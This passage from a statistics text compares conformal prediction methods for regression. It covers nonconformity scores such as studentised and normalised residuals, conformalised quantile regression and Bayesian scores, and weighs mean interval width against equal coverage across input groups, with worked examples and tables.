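where c = ε(1 − ε)z/(4f(z)²), which is 3.5 at the 90% level and 30.5 at 99%. This leaves out a small effect of rounding k up to a whole number. Full conformal prediction uses all n observations for both purposes, so roughly the same formula applies with n in place of both n₁ and m. For ten features and 1,000 observations, the average excess over the true width is:

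| Method | Excess at 90% | Excess at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Split, 200 for fitting and 800 for calibration | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| Split, 500 and 500 | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Split, 800 and 200 | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| Full conformal | 0.6% | 1.1% |

The best split has a ratio of fitting to calibration data of n₁/m = √(zd/c), which puts about 68% of the data into fitting at the 90% level and 48% at 99%. A higher confidence level requires more calibration data because the quantile is harder to estimate. If d is small compared with n, the excess under the best split is at most twice that of full conformal prediction, since (√A + √B)² ≤ 2(A + B).

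In simulations with five features, between 100 and 2,000 observations and three kinds of noise, Das and colleagues found the shortest 90% intervals when about half the data was used for fitting. The formula gives 61% for fitting, but both splits produce intervals of almost the same width. With 500 observations, the average excess is 0.045 at 61% and 0.048 at an even split, on a width of 3.29.

An even split is a poor default for methods that learn slowly. For kernel smoothing with d features, Das and colleagues show that the number of fitting points, n₁, should grow like m to the power 1 + d/4, where m is the number of calibration points. In large samples, almost all the data should therefore go into fitting. They also propose estimating the best share by trying several on small subsamples and extrapolating to the full sample. If the subsamples include calibration points, the exact coverage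 guarantee no longer strictly applies, although choosing one share from a short list should do little harm.

The extra width grows quickly when the sample is small relative to the number of features. With ten features and 100 observations, the formula gives a width of 3.51 for full conformal prediction and 3.78 for an even split, close to the 3.53 and 3.84 in the simulation by Lei and colleagues. Nearly all of the difference between the two methods comes from fitting ten coefficients to 50 observations instead of 100.

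## Other nonconformity measures and intervals of varying width

The intervals so far use plain residuals, signed or absolute, as scores, and in large samples their width is nearly the same at every input. Keeping the ridge fit and changing only the score can give intervals whose width varies with the input.

### Deleted and studentised residuals

The leave-one-out error, used earlier to choose the penalty, can also serve as the score. It is then called the *deleted residual* and equals eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), where eᵢ is the ordinary residual in the dataset that includes the test point and hᵢ = xᵢ'(X'X + xx' + aI)⁻¹xᵢ is the leverage of observation i. *Conformal predictive distributions with kernels* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues, 2017) describes the *studentised residual*, eᵢ/√(1 − hᵢ), as half-way between the ordinary and deleted residuals.

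For the test point, 1 − h equals 1/(1 + g), so the ordinary residual is (y − ŷ)/(1 + g), the studentised residual is (y − ŷ)/√(1 + g), and the deleted residual is y − ŷ.

In the four-point example with a = 1 and a test input of 1, the squared inputs and the penalty sum to 12. The outer points have leverage 4/12, and the inner points and the test point have 1/12, so deletion multiplies the outer residuals by 1.5 and the others by 1.09. The 60% interval widens from [0.67, 3.20] with ordinary signed residuals to [0, 3.20] with deleted residuals, an increase in width from 2.53 to 3.20. We can check the lower end by adding the point (1, 0) to the data. The slope becomes 1.83, and the test point and the outer point at −2 both have a deleted residual of −2.

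Both scores guarantee 60% coverage. Ordinary residuals give the narrower interval for test inputs between −1.74 and 1.74, and deleted residuals do outside that range.

| Test input x | Width, ordinary | Width, studentised | Width, deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.51 | 3.14 |
| 1 | 2.53 | 2.83 | 3.20 |
| 2 | 3.81 | 3.58 | 3.39 |
| 3 | 6.50 | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 12.86 | 5.51 | 3.03 |
| 6 | infinite | 7.67 | 2.69 |

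With a larger training set, as the test input moves away from the data, the interval widens in proportion to 1 + g for ordinary residuals and √(1 + g) for studentised residuals. For deleted residuals it does not widen, because y − ŷ is compared with leave-one-out errors from typical training inputs.

Studentising gives the same factor √(1 + g) as the Bayesian ridge interval because it divides each residual by a multiple of its standard deviation under the Bayesian model. Let H be the matrix that turns the n + 1 labels into fitted values, so that the residuals are (I − H)Y. Under the Bayesian model with the right penalty, the labels have covariance σ²(I + XX'/a), where X now includes the test input. This equals σ²(I − H)⁻¹, so the residuals have covariance σ²(I − H) and eᵢ has variance σ²(1 − hᵢ). Studentised residuals therefore all have the same variance, whatever the positions of the inputs.

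With ordinary or deleted signed residuals, an observation with extremely high leverage can keep the test residual from rising relative to some training residuals as the candidate label rises, which is why the ordinary interval at x = 6 is infinite. Vovk and colleagues prove that this never happens with studentised residuals, for linear or kernel ridge regression and any positive penalty. The studentised interval is therefore finite at every test input if there are enough training points for the confidence level.

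When the leverages are nearly equal, the three scores rank the observations the same way and give nearly the same interval. This happens with few features and many observations, and in the high-dimensional limit when the inputs have equal scales. The choice of score matters most in small samples and at unusual inputs.

### Dividing by the expected error

To account for noise that varies with the input, the score needs an estimate of that noise. The *normalised score* is |y − ŷ|/σ̂(x), where σ̂(x) estimates how large the error at x tends to be. In split conformal prediction, if q is the k-th smallest normalised score in the calibration set, the interval is

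ŷ ± qσ̂(x), with width 2qσ̂(x).

Only the relative size of σ̂ at different inputs matters, since doubling it everywhere halves q. The estimate can come from any model that does not use the calibration set.

Lei and colleagues tested the normalised score on 1,000 observations from a curve whose noise increased along the input. At the 90% level, the mean interval width was 1.105, compared with 1.247 for plain residuals. Coverage was close to 90% across the input range, whereas the fixed-width intervals covered too often at the low-noise end and too rarely at the high-noise end. When the noise was constant, normalising made the intervals slightly wider, because σ̂ then adds only random variation.

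*Regression Conformal Prediction with Nearest Neighbours* (Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman, 2011) compares six nonconformity scores for a method that predicts the average label of the k nearest training points. Each score divides the residual by an estimate of the expected error. Two scores base this estimate on the distance to the neighbours, since a prediction from distant neighbours is less reliable. Two use the standard deviation of the neighbours' labels, and two combine both measures. In each pair, one score adds the measure to a constant or to the other measure, and the second score uses exponentials.

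The table shows how much the exponential scores reduce interval width compared with absolute residuals in split conformal prediction. The widths are means that leave out the narrowest and widest tenth of the intervals.

| Data | Distance, 90% | Label spread, 90% | Both, 90% | Distance, 99% | Label spread, 99% | Both, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 13% | 17% | 21% | 17% | 6% | 23% |
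| Age of abalones | 7% | 11% | 10% | 13% | 8% | 13% |
| Computer activity | 10% | 12% | 13% | 16% | 14% | 19% |
| Robot arm, position | 1% | 1% | 3% | 3% | −1% | 4% |
| Bank queues | 9% | 25% | 27% | 22% | 8% | 24% |
| Robot arm, acceleration | 2% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 2% | 8% |

Label spread usually did better than distance at 90%, and distance did better at 99% on every dataset. The 99% intervals depend on the few largest scores, and label spread sometimes produces very large ones because a standard deviation from as few as four labels can be close to zero by chance. Combining the two measures gave the most consistent gains. These figures probably overstate the gains from normalised scores somewhat, because leaving out the widest tenth of intervals removes more from a method whose widths vary. The median overstates them more, and on the bank data the median width fell by 41% with label spread.

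Only the distance scores work with exact full conformal prediction. The label-spread scores use the neighbours' labels, which can include the candidate label, so the residuals divided by σ̂ are no longer linear in the candidate. This restriction mattered little in practice. On the abalone data, split conformal prediction with the combined score gave a width of 5.99, compared with 6.23 for full conformal prediction with the distance score, and took 29 seconds instead of 51 minutes.

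Papadopoulos and colleagues also simulated 100 datasets from a Gaussian process with constant noise. Estimating σ̂ was unnecessary for these data, but normalising changed the width of the 90% intervals by less than 1%.

A larger comparison comes from drug discovery, where the label is usually pIC50, the negative base-10 logarithm of the concentration at which a compound halves a target's activity. Cortés-Ciriano and Bender (2019), in *Concepts and Applications of Conformal Prediction in Computational Drug Discovery*, describe a 2018 benchmark by Svensson and colleagues on 29 datasets with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The six denominators were based on

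- the standard deviation of the trees' predictions,
- the range between their 10th and 90th percentiles,
- a separate model trained to predict the error,
- the distance to the centre of the training data in a two-dimensional projection,
- the mean distance to the five nearest neighbours in that projection,
- the same distance in a second kind of projection.

All six measures gave valid intervals. The exponential of the trees' standard deviation gave the narrowest, with an average width of 1.65 units, which corresponds to a factor of about 45 in concentration. The percentile range and the error model gave slightly wider intervals. The exponential is never below 1, so a compound on which the trees happen to agree closely cannot get an extreme score.

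A random forest can compute σ̂ from the disagreement between its trees, but ridge regression needs a second model fitted to the residuals. The training residuals understate the errors on new data because the first model was fitted to make them small. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, point out that a neural network can fit its training data almost perfectly, which leaves residuals too close to zero to train σ̂. One remedy is to predict each fifth of the fitting data from the other four and train σ̂ on those errors. *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (2026) does this and reports that without it the method offered no improvement over a fixed width. For ridge regression, the deleted residuals serve the same purpose and require only one fit.

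### Conformalised quantile regression

One can also predict the two ends of the interval directly, instead of predicting the centre and then the spread. Quantile regression fits a rule whose predictions should lie above a chosen share of the labels. To estimate the 95% quantile, it replaces squared error with a loss of 0.95 per unit of error when the label is above the estimate and 0.05 per unit when it is below. One can add a ridge penalty to this loss too.

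Fitting the 5% and 95% quantiles gives a 90% interval [l(x), u(x)], but with no guarantee. *Conformalised quantile regression* corrects it with the score

max(l(x) − y, y − u(x)),

which is the distance by which the label falls outside the interval, or minus the distance to the nearer end if it falls inside. If q is the k-th smallest calibration score, the final interval is [l(x) − q, u(x) + q]. Its width is u(x) − l(x) + 2q, and q is negative if the original interval was too wide.

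Romano and colleagues compared the scores on 11 standard datasets at the 90% level, with 20 random splits of each and labels divided by their mean absolute value. Coverage was between 89.9% and 90.4% in every case, and the mean widths were:

| Model | Absolute residuals | Normalised | Quantile regression, conformalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 3.06 | 2.94 | not tested |
| Random forest | 2.24 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
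| Neural network | 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.40 |

Normalising narrowed the ridge intervals by only 4%, while replacing ridge regression with a random forest narrowed them by 27%. On these datasets, the linear model widened the intervals more than the unnormalised score did. For the neural network, quantile regression gave intervals 23% narrower than normalising did. Without the conformal correction, the network's quantile intervals were wider, at 1.49, and had only 88.5% coverage. Romano and colleagues tuned the quantile levels by cross-validation for the corrected random forests, which accounts for part of the corrected forests' advantage over the uncorrected ones.

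The correction allows most of the misses to fall on one side. Calibrating the two ends separately guarantees a miss rate of at most 5% on each side, but it raised the neural network's mean width from 1.40 to 1.58.

A quantile fit is also specific to its confidence level. Reusing it at another level moves both ends of the interval by the same constant at every input, whereas the true quantiles move by different amounts at different inputs if the noise varies. A normalised score uses the same σ̂ at every level. Quantile regression also needs inputs that predict the quantiles. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) predicted human ratings from the probabilities that a vision–language model assigns to each rating. These probabilities predicted the quantiles so poorly that the corrected intervals covered almost the whole rating scale at every input. A score based on an estimated density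 gave a width of 2.97 with slight undercoverage, and a variance-adjusted score gave 3.21.

### Scores from a Bayesian model

A Bayesian model gives a probability density for each label given all the other observations. The negative of this density is a valid nonconformity score, since it is high for labels that are improbable under the model. *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (Ashouritaklimi, Cortinovis and Caron, 2026) cites a 2023 theorem by Peter Hoff, which states that if the parameters really come from the prior, no conformal procedure with at least the same coverage gives smaller prediction sets on average than this score does.

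For ridge regression, this score is close to one we have already met. Given the other observations, the label of observation i is Gaussian around its leave-one-out prediction, with variance σ²/(1 − hᵢ). Minus the logarithm of the density is therefore, apart from a constant,

tᵢ²/(2σ²) + ½ log(1/(1 − hᵢ)),

where tᵢ is the studentised residual. The optimal score under the Bayesian model is thus the size of the studentised residual plus a small surcharge for leverage.

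If the prior is wrong, the sets stay valid but can become very wide. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues limit this loss by putting the Bayesian model only on the residuals of a fixed predictor. The usual score |r| assumes that the residuals are centred at zero. Measuring the distance from the mean residual r̄ of the other observations allows for bias, but r̄ is noisy in small samples. Their compromise is |r − br̄|, where

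b = 1 − s²/(nr̄²), or 0 if this is negative,

and s² is the variance of the residuals. If r̄ is no larger than chance would explain, b is 0 and the score is the usual one. If r̄ is large, b approaches 1.

They tested the score on predicting people's ages from photographs, using ten calibration points and 300 repetitions. The random forest was trained on people aged 18 to 50. On people in that range, the mean width was 3.39 for the usual score, 3.63 for the distance from the mean and 3.50 for the compromise. On people over 50, whose ages the forest underestimates, the widths were 7.86, 2.92 and 2.90, in the same order. Conformalised quantile regression gave 7.45, and a conventional Gaussian prior centred at zero gave 5.02. With 50 calibration points, the mean widths for the three scores were within 0.01 of each other on the younger group, so protecting against bias then barely widens the intervals.

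### Two groups with different noise

To see what varying the width can achieve, suppose we know the mean of the label at every input. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation 1 at half the inputs and 3 at the other half. We compare three rules with unlimited calibration data.

The fixed-width rule uses absolute residuals |r|, and the normalised rule divides them by the true standard deviation σ. The density rule keeps every label whose density given the input is above a common cut-off, and by the earlier argument about efficiency it has the smallest mean width. For Gaussian noise, the density rule is equivalent to using the score r²/(2σ²) + log σ, so a label two standard deviations out gets a higher score in the noisy group than in the quiet one.

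| Level | Rule | Width, quiet group | Width, noisy group | Mean width | Coverage, quiet | Coverage, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Fixed width | 7.69 | 7.69 | 7.69 | 99.99% | 80% |
| 90% | Normalised | 3.29 | 9.87 | 6.58 | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | Density | 4.09 | 8.45 | 6.27 | 96% | 84% |
| 50% | Fixed width | 2.16 | 2.16 | 2.16 | 72% | 28% |
| 50% | Normalised | 1.35 | 4.05 | 2.70 | 50% | 50% |
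| 50% | Density | 2.98 | 1.03 | 2.01 | 86% | 14% |

At 90% confidence, the fixed width must be large enough to cover 80% of the noisy labels, and the quiet group needs only a small fraction of that width. Normalising cuts the mean width by 14%. At 50%, it makes the intervals 25% wider on average than a fixed width. A valid 50% method can get most of its coverage from the quiet group, where narrow intervals are enough, but normalising prevents this by giving both groups equal coverage. The mean widths are equal at a confidence level of about 80%.

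The density rule has the smallest mean width at both levels, but at 50% it gives narrower intervals to the noisy group than to the quiet one. At levels below 43%, it gives the noisy group an empty set. Using the width of its intervals as a measure of uncertainty would therefore be misleading.

In practice, the density rule needs an estimate of the whole density at each input, for example from a histogram fitted by a neural network. Lei and colleagues note that if the noise has the same symmetric, single-peaked distribution at every input, the density ranks labels exactly as the absolute residual does, so estimating the density brings no benefit.

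### What the average over all levels misses

The level-averaged width is the mean width averaged over all levels at which the interval is finite. For normalised scores in split conformal prediction, it has a simple form when the calibration points and the test point are independent draws.

1. Calibration point i has residual size Rᵢ and score Rᵢ/σ̂(xᵢ). It counts towards p(y) when |y − ŷ|/σ̂(x) is at most this score.
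2. These labels y form an interval of length Lᵢ = 2σ̂(x)Rᵢ/σ̂(xᵢ). The level-averaged width at x is the mean of the Lᵢ.
3. The test input is independent of calibration point i, so the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values. Averaged over test inputs and calibration sets, the width is

2 · E[σ̂] · E[R/σ̂].

With a constant σ̂, the level-averaged width is 2E[R], the same as for fixed-width intervals. With the correct σ̂, R/σ̂ has the same distribution at every input, so E[σ̂] · E[R/σ̂] = E[σ̂ · R/σ̂] = E[R], and the level-averaged width is again 2E[R]. In the two-group example both rules give 3.19, although only the normalised rule covers the two groups equally. Normalising makes the intervals narrower on average at high levels and wider at low ones, and these differences cancel exactly when averaged over all levels.

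The formula also gives the best scaling for this criterion. Let m(x) be the expected size of the error at x. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E[σ̂] · E[m/σ̂] is at least (E[√m])², with equality when σ̂ is proportional to √m. Tuning σ̂ by the level-averaged width therefore corrects for only part of the difference in noise. In the example, dividing by √σ lowers the level-averaged width from 3.19 to 2.98. At the 90% level, it gives a mean width of 6.35, compared with 6.58 when dividing by σ, but its coverage is 98% in the quiet group and 82% in the noisy one.

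If σ̂ varies in a way unrelated to the error, it always increases the level-averaged width, because E[σ̂] · E[1/σ̂] is greater than 1 unless σ̂ is constant. Suppose the noise is the same everywhere but σ̂ is 1 or 2 at random. The level-averaged width rises by 12.5%, and the 90% interval becomes 19% wider on average. Adding 1 to σ̂ makes it 2 or 3, and the rise in the level-averaged width falls to 4%. Such offsets are common, and Romano and colleagues found that an offset of 1 improved the normalised intervals considerably. The offset dampens random errors in σ̂, but it also moves the score away from equal coverage and towards a smaller mean width.

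### Narrow on average or equally reliable everywhere

The density rule and the normalised rule serve different purposes, and a better estimate of the noise does not remove the difference between them. The density rule has a smaller mean width because its coverage differs between the groups.

Mean width is the right target for someone who makes many predictions, if each unit of width is equally burdensome and each miss equally harmful. A laboratory that must test every concentration within each interval is in roughly this position. Covering the noisy compounds takes more tests per success, so covering them as often as the others would waste part of its budget. The density rule also has the advantage of guaranteeing only marginal coverage, which the data can support.

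Most people receive only one prediction interval, however, and will take "90%" as a statement about their own case. Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2023), in *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression*, add that the difficult inputs are usually the ones that matter most. In their example, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in one group and 0.5 in another. Fixed-width intervals with 80% overall coverage contain every label in the first group and 60% of those in the second.

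They also work out when normalising gives equal coverage at every input. Coverage is equal if the label is μ(x) + σ(x)ξ, where the noise ξ is independent of the input, and the estimates of μ and σ are correct, with σ needed only up to a constant factor. If the shape of the noise changes between inputs, coverage can differ even with a perfect σ. For example, an interval of 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the mean contains 95% of Gaussian labels but every label from a uniform distribution.

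Calibrating each group of inputs separately avoids this assumption. The inputs can be grouped by the size of σ̂, for instance. Taking a quantile of the scores within each group guarantees coverage in every group, but each quantile is then based on fewer calibration points. With 100 calibration points in ten equal groups, each 90% interval depends on the largest score in its group. Dewolf and colleagues therefore study normalised scores as a way to avoid splitting the calibration set, but note that only the separate quantiles guarantee coverage in each group.

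The extra width needed for equal coverage depends on the confidence level. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 3, the normalised intervals are on average 35% wider than those of the density rule at the 50% level, 5% wider at 90% and 2% wider at 99%. At the levels people usually choose, and with differences in noise of this size, the extra width is small enough to make equal coverage the better default.

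The density rule undercovers noisy inputs more severely when the noise is concentrated in a few inputs. Suppose 5% of inputs have a standard deviation of 10 and the rest have 1. The normalised 90% intervals have a mean width of 4.77. The density rule reduces this to 3.68 by covering 94.7% of the quiet inputs and returning an empty set for every noisy one. Its marginal coverage is still exactly 90%, so anyone comparing methods only by coverage and mean width would choose it. Reporting coverage separately for the inputs with the largest σ̂ would reveal the problem.
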